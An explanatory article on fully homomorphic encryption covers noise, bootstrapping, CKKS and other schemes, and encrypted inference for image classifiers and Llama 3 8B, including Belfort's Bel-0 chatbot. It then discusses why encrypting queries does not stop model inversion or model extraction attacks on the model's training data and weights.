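Multiplication causes two problems. The first is that the ciphertext gets longer. In the toy, the two ciphertexts hide 21 (the message 2, scaled, plus its error) and 28 (the message 3). Written out with unknown secret numbers s₁ and s₂, their product is

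(97 − 7s₁ − 11s₂)(7 − 20s₁ − 4s₂).

Multiplying out the brackets gives terms in s₁², s₁s₂ and s₂², so the result has six coefficients instead of three, and another multiplication would add more. The server shortens the ciphertext back to three coefficients using an evaluation key, which contains encryptions of s₁², s₁s₂ and s₂². This step, called relinearisation, adds a little noise.

The second problem is that the errors grow much faster. Suppose that the modulus is large enough to hold the product. The hidden value is then 21 × 28 = 588. The scale is now 10 × 10 = 100, so this stands for 5.88 and rounds correctly to 6. But if the second error had been +2 instead of −2, the product would have been 21 × 32 = 672, which rounds to 7. The sum would still have been right, at 53. In general, with scale Δ, messages m₁ and m₂ and errors e₁ and e₂,

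(Δm₁ + e₁)(Δm₂ + e₂) = Δ²m₁m₂ + Δ(m₁e₂ + m₂e₁) + e₁e₂.

Multiplying two ciphertexts multiplies each one's error by the other's message. In a simple integer scheme that Gentry describes, adding two ciphertexts with 10-bit errors gives an error of at most about 11 bits, while multiplying them gives an error of about 20 bits. Multiplying two such products gives about 40 bits.

The important number is therefore how many multiplications happen one after another, which cryptographers call multiplicative depth. To compute x⁸, a server could multiply by x seven times, for a depth of seven. It could also square x, square the result and square that, for a depth of three. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes depth as the main burden of training on encrypted data.

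A designer who needs more depth can choose a larger modulus, but if the errors stay the same size, they become smaller relative to the modulus and the secret becomes easier to find. The designer then has to lengthen the secret to restore security, which slows every operation. At the same security level, Bossuat and colleagues allow a modulus of at most 430 bits with a secret of 16,384 numbers, and 1,747 bits with 65,536. Even with a larger modulus, the designer has to fix the depth in advance.

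### How bootstrapping removes the limit

The client could remove the noise by decrypting the ciphertext and encrypting the message again, but then it would have to take part throughout the computation. Gentry found a method, which he called bootstrapping, that lets the server do something equivalent without learning the message.

1. The client creates two key pairs. It encrypts the first secret key with the second public key and gives the result to the server.
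2. The server computes until a ciphertext under the first key is almost too noisy to decrypt.
3. The server treats this ciphertext as ordinary data. It runs the decryption procedure on it homomorphically, using the encrypted copy of the first secret key.
4. The output is the same message, now encrypted under the second key.

The trick works because decryption is a computation, and the server can run any shallow enough computation on encrypted inputs. Here, the encrypted input is the key. Decryption removes the old noise by rounding. Running it homomorphically adds new noise, but the amount depends on how complicated decryption is, not on how noisy the old ciphertext was. If the new noise leaves room for at least one more operation, the server can perform it, refresh the ciphertext and continue indefinitely.

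In the jewellery shop, the gloves go stiff after a minute, so the jeweller puts the key to the first box inside a second box. When the first box's gloves stiffen, the worker pushes that box into the second one, unlocks it with the second box's gloves and carries on working there.

Gentry's early schemes couldn't quite run their own decryption. He solved this by publishing a hint about the secret key, which let whoever produced a ciphertext do part of the decryption work in advance. This required the extra assumption that nobody could recover the key from the hint.

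The client can encrypt a secret key under the matching public key and use that one copy throughout a long computation, instead of making a long chain of keys, each encrypted under the next. The basic guarantee doesn't cover this, because it concerns messages that an attacker could choose, and an attacker who doesn't know the secret key can't choose it. Designers assume that encrypting a key this way is safe, an assumption called circular security. Gentry knew of no attack that exploited this in his scheme, but noted that circular security is usually hard to prove.

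### Thousands of numbers in one ciphertext

The toy scheme is wasteful because it uses three numbers to hide one. With a secret of 16,384 numbers, each message would need 16,385 numbers, so encrypting 16,384 messages one by one would take about 268 million. Ring-LWE can encrypt the same messages together using only 32,768 numbers.

It does this by replacing lists of numbers with polynomials. A polynomial has N coefficients, and any power of X that gets too high wraps around according to the rule Xᴺ = −1. Take N = 2, the secret 3 + 5X and the random polynomial 7 + 11X. Their product is

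21 + 35X + 33X + 55X² = (21 − 55) + 68X = 67 + 68X (modulo 101).

Each of its two coefficients can hide a message once the client has added an error to it. Plain LWE would require two separate random lists for this. Here, the secret numbers 3 and 5 are multiplied by 7 and −11 in the first coefficient and by 11 and 7 in the second, so the client can use the same two random numbers for both. Computers can also multiply polynomials quickly, in roughly N log N steps instead of N².

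Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the efficiency depends on this regularity. The regularity might also help an attacker. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits such structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack is far from practical against current encryption standards and doesn't extend to plain LWE.

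Polynomials also allow packing, which places many numbers in one ciphertext so that one operation acts on all of them. A polynomial can store numbers as its values at chosen points. For example, 3 + 2X equals 5 at X = 1 and 1 at X = −1, while 4 − X equals 3 and 5 at those points. Their product, 12 + 5X − 2X², equals 15 and 5 at the same points, so one multiplication of polynomials has multiplied both pairs of numbers. Real schemes choose points at which the wrap-around rule doesn't change the values.

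In CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted neural networks use, a ciphertext has N/2 slots, each holding one number. When N is 65,536, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, enough for two scans of 128 by 128 pixels. In one of Bossuat and colleagues' parameter sets for this N, the ciphertext modulus has 1,464 bits, so a fresh ciphertext takes up about 24 megabytes.

To combine numbers in different slots, the server must first move them. A rotation shifts every number by a chosen number of places, and those that fall off one end reappear at the other. To add up the four slots (1, 2, 3, 4), the server rotates them by two places to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds this to the original, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates that sum by one place and adds the rotated copy to it, which gives (10, 10, 10, 10). For 32,768 slots, the same method takes 15 rotations.

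Rotating the slots produces a ciphertext that only a rearranged version of the secret key can decrypt. The server uses an evaluation key to convert it into one that the original key can decrypt, an operation called key-switching. Zhu and colleagues note that key-switching takes up most of the running time of packed CKKS computations on graphics cards, so programmers try to arrange data to need few rotations.

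### Exact integers, approximate reals or look-up tables

Three families of scheme are in wide use, and they differ mainly in what kind of number they handle well.

BGV and BFV compute with exact integers. BFV scales its messages much as the toy does, and rounds the noise away at the end. The integers wrap around at a limit the designer chooses. If the limit is 65,537, then 60,000 + 10,000 comes out as 4,463, so the designer has to know roughly how large the results can get.

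CKKS computes with approximate real numbers. The noise stays in the result instead of being rounded away, and counts as part of the error that any calculation with decimals involves. With a scale of 10 and a total error of −1, the toy sum would come out as 4.9 instead of 5. With a scale of 1,000 and the same error, it would come out as 4.999. Real scales are much larger. One of Bossuat and colleagues' parameter sets uses a scale of about 2³⁸ and keeps roughly 22 bits of precision, or six to seven decimal digits.

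The scale grows with every multiplication, so CKKS has to bring it back down. In the toy product, the hidden value was 588 at a scale of 100. The server can't see this value, but it can divide every number in the ciphertext by 10 and round the results. The hidden value then becomes about 59 at a scale of 10, which stands for about 5.9. This step, called rescaling, also shrinks most of the noise, though rounding adds a small new error.

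Rescaling also divides the modulus, and the server can't simply enlarge it again. Designers therefore make the modulus a product of primes, nearly all about as large as the scale, and each rescaling removes one. The parameter set with a scale of 2³⁸ has a 307-bit modulus, enough for seven multiplications in a row, or seven levels. Multiplying by an unencrypted number normally uses a level too, but additions and rotations don't.

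Bootstrapping restores the modulus, but it uses up some levels itself. In two parameter sets that Bossuat and colleagues give, it uses 19 levels, leaving 10 for useful work in one set and 6 in the other. Between 12 and 13 of the 19 are used to take a remainder after division. That step is easy on readable numbers, but on encrypted ones the server has to approximate it with additions and multiplications.

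TFHE, also called CGGI after its designers' initials, works with single bits or integers of a few bits. Its strength is fast bootstrapping, which took less than 0.1 seconds in the 2016 paper that introduced the scheme. While refreshing a ciphertext, the server can also replace the hidden value with the matching entry in a table. For a value between 0 and 15, a table with 0 in its first eight places and 1 in the rest tests whether the value is at least 8. A larger table needs larger parameters and takes longer.

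| | BGV and BFV | CKKS | TFHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Exact integers | Approximate real or complex numbers | Bits or small integers |
| Numbers in one ciphertext | Often thousands | Often thousands | Usually one |
| Bootstrapping | Slow, so designers often avoid it | Slow, but refreshes all slots together | Fast, and applies a table at the same time |
| Good at | Counts and exact totals | Averages and weighted sums | Comparisons and yes-or-no decisions |

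A count of patients must be exact, which favours BGV or BFV. A neural network mostly computes weighted sums of real numbers, and a small error in each sum is usually tolerable, so most designers of encrypted networks choose CKKS.

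## How is a neural network run on encrypted data, and at what cost?

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply numbers by weights and add up the products, and non-linear functions, which compare, divide or take exponentials. CKKS can compute the linear layers directly, but not the non-linear functions. Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues (2026), in *ELLMo*, attribute the computational overhead of encrypted language models to both, because the linear layers need computationally intensive rotations and replacing the non-linear functions takes long chains of multiplications.

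Suppose a clinic sends a scan to the hospital's classifier on the cloud company's server. The clinic holds the secret key, and the server holds the unencrypted weights.

1. The clinic shrinks the scan to 128 by 128 pixels, packs the 16,384 brightness values into the slots of a ciphertext and sends it. It has already sent its evaluation keys, which the server keeps for later queries.
2. The server applies the first layer's weights, using multiplications and rotations.
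3. The server applies a polynomial in place of the non-linear function.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every layer, and bootstraps the ciphertexts whenever they run out of levels.
5. It returns the encrypted scores. The clinic decrypts them and picks the highest, a comparison that is trivial on readable numbers.

With a language model, the client first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, an embedding has 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 128 tokens therefore fills 16 ciphertexts of 32,768 slots each.

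### Multiplying by the weights

CKKS multiplies slot by slot, but each output of a linear layer is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The usual solution is to read the weight matrix along its diagonals. For example, if the weights form the rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1), and the encrypted input is (5, 1, 2), the correct output is (9, 7, 13).

The diagonals, wrapped around at the edge of the table, are (1, 1, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (1, 0, 1). The server multiplies the first by the input, the second by the input rotated one place and the third by the input rotated two places:

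(1, 1, 1) × (5, 1, 2) = (5, 1, 2)

(2, 3, 2) × (1, 2, 5) = (2, 6, 10)

(1, 0, 1) × (2, 5, 1) = (2, 0, 1)

The three results add up to (9, 7, 13). The layer uses only one level, because no multiplication depends on another.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 4,096 diagonals, and rotating the input separately for each would be very slow. Instead, the server can rotate the input by 0 to 63 places, use those 64 versions to build 64 partial sums, and then rotate the partial sums by multiples of 64. That takes 126 rotations. (The weights in each partial sum have to be shifted to match, which costs little because they are readable.)

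Even when the weights aren't encrypted, the server can't multiply a ciphertext by a diagonal until it has encoded the diagonal as a polynomial of the same kind. If the ciphertext modulus has ten primes and each takes 8 bytes, an encoded weight takes 160 bytes instead of the usual 2, and all of Llama's weights would need about 1.3 terabytes. A server that can't store that much has to encode weights during the computation. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted an earlier system, THOR, to Llama and found that this encoding was the main bottleneck in the linear layers. Their own system, Themis, arranges the data so that the server can encode a diagonal once and use it on several ciphertexts.

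Llama is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and its layers also have an attention step, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and multiplies queries by keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets. Queries and keys both come from the encrypted prompt, so the server has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which also requires a key-switch.

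### Polynomials in place of comparisons

ReLU, a common non-linear function in image classifiers, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. A server can't apply it directly because it can't see which numbers are negative. It has to use a polynomial that stays close to ReLU over some interval. For inputs between −4 and 4, the quadratic with the smallest maximum error is

p(x) = x²/8 + x/2 + 1/4,

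which is never off by more than 0.25.

| Input | ReLU | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 40.25 |
| −4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 20 | 20 | 60.25 |

The polynomial can be badly wrong outside the interval. An input of −20 should give 0 but gives 40.25. If the layers in between leave that number unchanged, applying the same polynomial twice more gives about 223 and then about 6,300. One value outside the interval can therefore ruin the whole answer, and the server can't detect the error because the values are encrypted.

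The designer could fit the polynomial to a wider interval. Between −40 and 40, however, the best quadratic is off by up to 2.5, and getting the error back down to 0.25 takes a polynomial of degree 22 or so. Computing x²² takes at least five multiplications in a row, where x² takes one. Fan and colleagues use a standard result to describe this trade-off. A polynomial can achieve a maximum error of τ if its degree is at least

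h × (C/τ)^(1/s),

where h is half the width of the interval, s measures how smooth the function is, and C is a constant that depends on the function. So the degree needed grows in proportion to the width. ReLU has a corner at 0, which gives it an s of only 1, and halving the error then doubles the degree. Llama uses SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)), which looks like ReLU with the corner rounded off and is easier to approximate.

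Softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into shares that add up to 1, is harder. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the total is 11.11 and the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. On unencrypted numbers, programmers first subtract the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from getting too big. Finding the largest encrypted score would take many approximate comparisons.

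Division needs a workaround too. To find 1/a, a server can start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − ay). With a = 11.11 and a first guess of 0.05, this gives 0.072, 0.086 and then 0.090, the last of which is correct to three decimal places. But if a is 50, the first step gives −0.025, and each later step moves further from the answer. The guess of 0.05 works only for totals below 40, so the designer again has to know the range in advance.

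Themis keeps the numbers small by shrinking the scores before computing softmax, then undoing the shrinking one doubling at a time. For each doubling, the server squares each share and divides it by the sum of the squares, which gives the shares for scores twice as large but uses additional levels. For example, scores of 1 and 0 have shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The squares are about 0.53 and 0.07, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12, the shares for scores of 2 and 0.

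Normalisation rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem of stray values, because the server has to approximate part of it too. Llama divides each number by the square root of the average of all the squares, so the server needs a polynomial that approximates the inverse square root. As the average rises from 0.01 to 100, the inverse square root falls from 10 to 0.1, with most of the drop near the bottom of the range. A curve of that shape is hard to approximate with a polynomial.

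Designers therefore put much of their effort into keeping a model's internal values small. In language models, a few values are far larger than the rest, partly because of special tokens at the start of the text. Following earlier work, Themis puts a fixed, public prefix before every prompt. The server can process this prefix in advance without encryption, and the private tokens after it produce more moderate values.

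Other large values appear in the same few positions of each token's list. Themis spreads them out by mixing the positions. For example, a list (8, 0, 0, 0) can become (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same Euclidean length but half the maximum. The developer builds the mixing, and the step that undoes it, into the weights beforehand. The model's answers don't change, and where the mixing fits into the weights, it adds no encrypted operations.

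To choose the intervals, Fan and colleagues recorded which values reached each function when the unencrypted model read sample text. Two general collections of English text gave similar ranges overall, but the ranges differed at some positions in the network. The researchers added safety margins, but noted that a future prompt could still produce values outside the intervals. A hospital that wanted to process clinical letters would be wise to repeat the measurement on such letters.

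### From handwritten digits to language models

For CryptoNets, presented in 2016, researchers at Microsoft trained a small network that squared its values instead of approximating ReLU. It recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and the calculation took 250 seconds. With one image in each slot, the server could process 4,096 images in that time, but a client with a single image had to wait just as long.

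Squaring doesn't extend well to deep networks, because repeated squaring makes large numbers enormous and shrinks small ones towards zero. Later designers kept ReLU and approximated it by chaining simple polynomials. Applying (3x − x³)/2 repeatedly, for instance, pushes numbers towards 1 or −1. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The result approximates the sign of x, and multiplying x by (1 + sign)/2 then approximates ReLU, which is x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Inputs must again stay within a limited interval, since an input of 2 gives −1, the wrong sign.

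Such chains use up many levels, so deep classifiers need bootstrapping. In 2021, Joon-Woo Lee and others ran ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on encrypted 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, which took nearly three hours per picture.

Small classifiers can now run on encrypted data in minutes on an ordinary processor. *Hackathon*, a set of slides from a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, describes a network that detects whether a 32 by 32 pixel picture shows a cat. The server took 77.8 seconds using nine processor threads, and the whole exchange took 90.1 seconds. The picture is only 3,072 numbers, but the client uploaded about 192 megabytes of ciphertext, plus 1.8 gigabytes of evaluation keys that it sends only once.

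Researchers next ran transformers on encrypted data. THOR ran BERT-base, a 2018 language model that classifies text but doesn't write it, in about ten minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card (GPU). *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) used a GPU to run encrypted text through GPT-2, an early model that does write text. DESILO (2026), the company behind THOR, announced in July that it had cut the time for BERT to about two minutes, with accuracy within about one percentage point of the unencrypted model.

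*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then ran THOR's published program for BERT on one A100 GPU in 24.6 seconds, 24.5 times faster than the original result. The model and type of GPU were the same, so the gain comes from better software.

Few results can be compared this directly. Shruthi Gorantala of Google, who co-leads a shared set of benchmarks for homomorphic encryption, said in DESILO's announcement that measurement conditions vary too much between results for systematic comparison. The benchmarks now include BERT, with THOR as the reference program.

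### How long does Llama take?

A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill) and then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). The time one stage takes is a poor guide to how long the other takes.

Themis handles the first stage. On one H100, a newer Nvidia GPU, it ran a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B in 366.4 seconds, using 58.9 gigabytes of the card's memory. Fan and colleagues also ran their adaptation of THOR with the same model, prompt, encryption parameters and hardware, which took 1,651.9 seconds, 4.51 times as long. Neither figure includes the time the client spends preparing and encrypting the prompt.

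You et al. measured the same stage on different hardware, also with 128 private tokens. Their system, TurboFHE, divides a program written for encrypted data among several GPUs. The table shows how long TurboFHE took to process the prompt.

| Type of GPU | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 133.1 s | 35.5 s |
| A100 | 156.7 s | 41.2 s |
| H100 | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 85.3 s | 21.6 s |

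TurboFHE and Themis used different packing, polynomials and encryption settings, so the gap between their H100 times doesn't show which system's software is better. TurboFHE's decrypted outputs differed from the correct values by about 0.035%, which is unlikely to change many answers.

Eight GPUs were less than four times as fast as one. Softmax and normalisation require several bootstrappings that must run one after another. Splitting a single bootstrapping among GPUs helps only a little, because the GPUs spend much of the time exchanging data. On H100s, it took 18.8 milliseconds with one GPU and 11.5 with eight. A company could use its eight GPUs more efficiently by giving each a different customer's prompt, but each answer would then take as long as it does on one GPU.

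For the second stage, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took under 100 seconds to generate each token with Llama 3 8B on a GPU. At 100 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take nearly three hours.

Two changes made it much faster. A server normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache, so that it only has to process the newest token at each step. Earlier encrypted systems packed their data on the assumption that its size was fixed, but the cache grows with every token. Yu and colleagues designed a packing that lets the server add a token's key and value with almost no extra computation.

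The other change makes use of empty slots. A single token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. Yu and colleagues fill the rest with copies of the same numbers, so that one multiplication can apply several diagonals at once. This took 7.2 times fewer rotations than an adapted version of an earlier method. On an ordinary processor, the complete system was 67 times faster than THOR, but THOR was built to process whole texts and doesn't use a KV cache.

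### A public chatbot with a shared key

On 30 November 2026, Belfort, a start-up from the Belgian university KU Leuven, released Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot that anyone could try online. It runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful GPUs. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that the chatbot starts answering within five seconds. It then generates 1.7 tokens per second, according to the *Current limitations* chapter of Belfort's white paper, so a 100-token answer takes about a minute.

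De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says this is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. The prototypes ran on other hardware, so the figure doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from Belfort's methods and how much from its eight GPUs.

All users of Belfort's public preview share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed, the starting number from which anyone can generate that key. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can therefore decrypt it, including Belfort and the company that runs the servers. Belfort tells people to use the preview only with test data. De Poorter also writes that only the user holds the key, which is how Belfort means the system to work but isn't true of the preview.

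The preview uses a shared key because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for every secret key it works with. A clinic with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second would need an hour to send its set, and a service with 1,000 clients would have to store 45 terabytes. Generating the keys also takes an hour, according to a WIRED report summarised in Clubic's *Ce chatbot chiffré peut répondre à vos questions* (2026). Belfort says that testers have already run the complete system with their own keys, and that each customer will have a separate key in future versions. If so, the underlying method doesn't require a shared key, and the preview lacks privacy only for the sake of convenience.

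Each request adds comparatively little traffic, about 0.5 megabytes, nearly all of it the encrypted prompt. Streaming a 100-token answer raises the total to about 1.4 megabytes.

A prompt to Bel-0 can have at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the prompt and answer together can total at most 513 tokens. No context carries over from one exchange to the next. Belfort suggests using Bel-0 for overnight work such as classifying or summarising records, but few medical records would fit in 100 words. Raising the limit would require spreading the prompt and the KV cache over more ciphertexts, which would increase the computation for every token.

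WIRED put the running cost at more than 600 times that of an ordinary model, and the speed at two words per second instead of 140. The cost is high partly because the preview serves one user at a time, whereas an ordinary service spreads the cost of its GPUs over many. Belfort estimates that several users sharing a single B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer, but it hasn't yet offered such a service.

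Even with separate keys, the server would see each request's network address, size and timing. The clinic would also have to trust the software on its own computer, which handles the prompt before encryption, and the clinic would have no proof that the server had run the right model.

### What could make it cheaper?

One possibility is an encryption scheme designed for the calculations that networks do most. In CKKS, the server has to assemble a matrix multiplication from rotations and slot-by-slot products. In March, DESILO (2026) announced a scheme by Craig Gentry and Yongwoo Lee built around matrix multiplication. The announcement gives no speed measurements. Even if the scheme makes the linear layers much faster, softmax and normalisation will still need approximations and bootstrapping.

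Better compilers may help too. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a machine, and one for encrypted data can also choose the packing, the encryption parameters and when to bootstrap. HEIR, an open-source project led by Google, does this for several encryption schemes, which spares programmers much specialist work. TurboFHE automatically divides work among GPUs. For one Llama layer on eight H100s, its plan was about 10% faster than one experts wrote by hand, and took about three minutes to find. The bigger benefit may be that nobody has to write a new plan for each type of machine.

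Several companies are building hardware for computing on encrypted data. Intel has developed an accelerator chip called Heracles, and Niobium (2026), an American company, has opened a cloud service to selected customers. Niobium uses FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task, and advertises up to twice the speed of any GPU or accelerator on the market. Belfort plans its own chips and aims to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house by 2029.

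An accelerator for encrypted networks needs very fast memory, which is expensive, as well as fast arithmetic. In tests by You and colleagues, the RTX 5090, a consumer card, could do about three times as many whole-number operations per second as the H100, but the H100 finished BERT in 15.0 seconds and the RTX 5090 took 17.8. The H100 can read its memory almost twice as fast, and most of its advantage came from steps that read large evaluation keys and encoded weights.

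Another option is to change the network itself. Llama's designers had no reason to avoid functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data, but Belfort says its next model, due in 2027, will be designed for encryption from the start.

### Encrypted computation in phones

Consumer products already use homomorphic encryption, but for much simpler calculations. Apple released a toolkit for app developers in August 2024, Clubic notes, and uses the same technology to recognise landmarks in the iPhone's photo library. A neural network on the phone processes the unencrypted photograph and turns a possible landmark into a short list of numbers. The phone encrypts the list, and Apple's server compares the encrypted list with those for known landmarks. The phone then decrypts the result.

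The server mainly multiplies and adds numbers, which BFV handles well and which doesn't need any approximated functions. The neural network, which needs the most computation, runs on the phone without encryption. The hospital could split its classifier the same way and have the clinics' computers run most of the layers, but it would then have to give every clinic a copy of those layers' weights.

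## Does encrypting queries stop model inversion?

In the usual arrangement, a clinic encrypts a scan, the cloud company's server runs the hospital's classifier on the ciphertext, and the clinic decrypts the scores. Only the clinic holds the secret key. This protects the clinic's patient, because the server can't read the scan, the activations (the values that pass from layer to layer) or the scores. It gives almost no protection to the patients whose scans trained the classifier, because anyone who can decrypt the scores can use them to attack the model.

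### What the server can no longer read

To avoid the overhead of encryption, a clinic might send an embedding instead of the raw data, hoping that it reveals less. An embedding is a list of numbers that a public network computes from the input. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tested how much embeddings reveal about a person's DNA.

Kreuer and colleagues used three models, DNABERT-2, Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2). Each computes a list of numbers for every token in a stretch of DNA, and users often average these lists into one. The team ran the models on millions of short stretches of the human reference genome, then trained a decoder network to turn the averaged lists back into DNA letters. An attacker could do the same, since the models and the genome are public.

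The researchers scored each reconstruction by counting the single-letter changes, insertions and deletions needed to correct it, dividing by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1. Random letters score between 0.34 and 0.44. For NTv2, the average score fell from 0.98 for stretches of 10 letters to 0.68 for stretches of 100. For Evo 2, it fell from almost 1.00 at 15 letters to 0.67 at 100. DNABERT-2 was harder to invert, with scores of 0.56 at 10 letters and 0.51 at 100.

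Imperfect reconstructions can still identify someone. In a second test, the attacker had the genomes of 1,000 people and the embeddings of 25-letter stretches from one of them. The attacker reconstructed the stretches, compared them with all 1,000 genomes and picked the best overall match. When the attacker knew where in the genome each stretch came from, and each included a spot where people commonly differ, 32 stretches were enough to pick the right person 99% of the time with Evo 2 or NTv2, compared with 256 for DNABERT-2. For stretches from random places, those numbers rose to 512 and 4,096. The test assumes that the attacker already has the target's genome, so the attacker learns whose embeddings they are and can link that person to any diagnosis stored with them.

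This attack is query recovery, although Kreuer and colleagues call it model inversion. The attacker reconstructs a new input rather than the model's training data. Encryption does stop it, because the decoder needs the numbers in the embedding, and a server that holds only a ciphertext can't supply them.

Encrypting an embedding can also add little computing time. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a system in which each client runs a public backbone on its own computer and sends the resulting features to a server, which applies an encrypted classifier head. Encrypting the features raised the time for that step from 5.4 to 39.0 milliseconds. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split and reports 0.4 to 2.2 seconds per query, compared with about a minute to run all of ResNet50, a common image classifier, on an encrypted image. In such a design, the hospital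 doesn't have to give away any of its own layers, because the clinic runs only public ones.

All this assumes a semi-honest server. A dishonest one can add noise of its choice to an encrypted scan without reading it. Moran and Juvekar (2019), in *Reconstructing Network Inputs with Additive Perturbation Signatures*, asked what such a server could learn if it could also tell whether the noise had changed the predicted label, perhaps from what the client did next. They measured how much noise it took to change the label in each of 100 random directions, and trained a decoder on these measurements. For handwritten digits, the decoder recovered the digit, its slant and the width of its strokes. These were preliminary results on tiny images, and the server must observe the client's reactions to hundreds of altered versions of one secret input. A clinic that decrypts one answer per scan and keeps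 it private wouldn't reveal those reactions.

### Why the attack on the model still works

The case against relying on encrypted queries to protect the training data is short.

1. The clinic decrypts the same scores that an unencrypted service would have sent it, apart from a tiny numerical error.
2. Black-box inversion uses only inputs that the attacker chooses and the scores that come back.
3. An attacker with a client's account can therefore encrypt each trial image, decrypt each set of scores and continue the search as before. Only the price per query changes.

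The numerical error in the first step does not stop an attacker who estimates gradients from small changes in the score, because the attacker can make those changes slightly larger so that they stand out from the error.

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) demonstrates a simpler attack, model extraction, on a working encrypted service. A laboratory's model multiplies four biomarkers by secret weights and adds a secret constant. The client encrypts four zeros and decrypts the answer, which is the constant. It then sends an encrypted 1 for the first biomarker and encrypted zeros for the rest. If the first answer was 2 and the second is 5, the first weight is 3. Repeating this for the other three biomarkers revealed all five secret numbers in five queries, with an error of about one part in ten trillion. The attack worked even though the laboratory's server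 received only encrypted queries and never sent out a weight.

The time each query takes matters for some attacks and hardly at all for others. In the warfarin attack, if the dosing formula were available only through an encrypted service, an attacker who knew everything about a patient except the VKORC1 genotype would need three queries, one for each possible genotype. At a minute per query, the attack would take three minutes.

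A face search takes much longer. Each gradient estimate needs about a thousand queries, which would take roughly 17 hours at a minute each, and a search needs many estimates. But these queries don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them in parallel. A service that packs many images into each ciphertext reduces the time per image further. At the speeds Wei and colleagues report, the thousand queries would take between 7 and 37 minutes even if sent one after another. The attacker could also use the encrypted service only to build a copy of the model, then run the search on the copy without sending the service any more queries.

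### What does a security proof promise?

Designers of encrypted services often prove that the client learns nothing beyond the output. The usual proof describes a simulator, a program that receives only what a party is entitled to know and generates a fake record of the messages that the party would see. If no efficient test can tell the fake record from a real one, the party learns nothing from the real messages that it couldn't have worked out from what it was entitled to know.

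The client is entitled to the answers to its queries. Kanpak and colleagues give the simulator these answers in their proof, and explain that no system that answers queries could meet a definition that withheld them. A service can therefore meet the proof's definition of security while the scores it returns reveal a person's face.

Nocker, Drexel and colleagues (2023), in *HE-MAN*, present tools for running ordinary neural networks on encrypted inputs, but they place model inversion and model extraction outside the scope of their work. They state that the client can't learn the weights, because the model never leaves its owner. This is true only of the messages in the protocol, since a client might still work out the weights from the model's answers. Wei and colleagues likewise treat the class probabilities that a client receives as "an intended API disclosure, not a breach". They aim to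 make copying the model no easier than it would be without encryption.

Other claims sound broader than they are. *A Pervasive, Efficient and Private Future* (2024) includes a proof that a "data reconstruction attack" on its protocol fails. The attacker in the proof has the encrypted result, and in one version the encrypted weights, but fails because they can't decrypt them. The proof doesn't cover attacks by the party who is supposed to decrypt the result.

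The table sets out who can learn what when the clinic holds the key and the weights sit on the server in readable form.

| Secret | Cloud company | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's scan | Hidden | Hidden | Already has it |
| Activations | Hidden | Hidden | Doesn't receive them, except in some designs |
| Scores or diagnosis | Hidden | Hidden | Decrypts them |
| Who sends queries, when and how many | Visible | Visible if the cloud company shares its records | Knows its own |
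| Weights | Readable | Already has them | Doesn't receive them, but may copy the model through queries |
| Training scans | Open to white-box attacks | Already has them | Open to black-box attacks |

An outsider who buys an account is in the same position as the clinic. An outsider who steals the weights from the server is in the same position as the cloud company for the last two rows of the table. Encrypting the queries does not affect the cloud company's attack on the training scans, because that attack needs only the weights.

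### What may get worse

A company that receives unencrypted queries can check them for signs of an attack, such as a stream of faces that differ only slightly. Kanpak and colleagues list several defences that a server can't use on encrypted queries because it can't read them. These include monitoring the pattern of inputs, giving misleading answers to strange inputs and demanding more computing work from suspicious clients.

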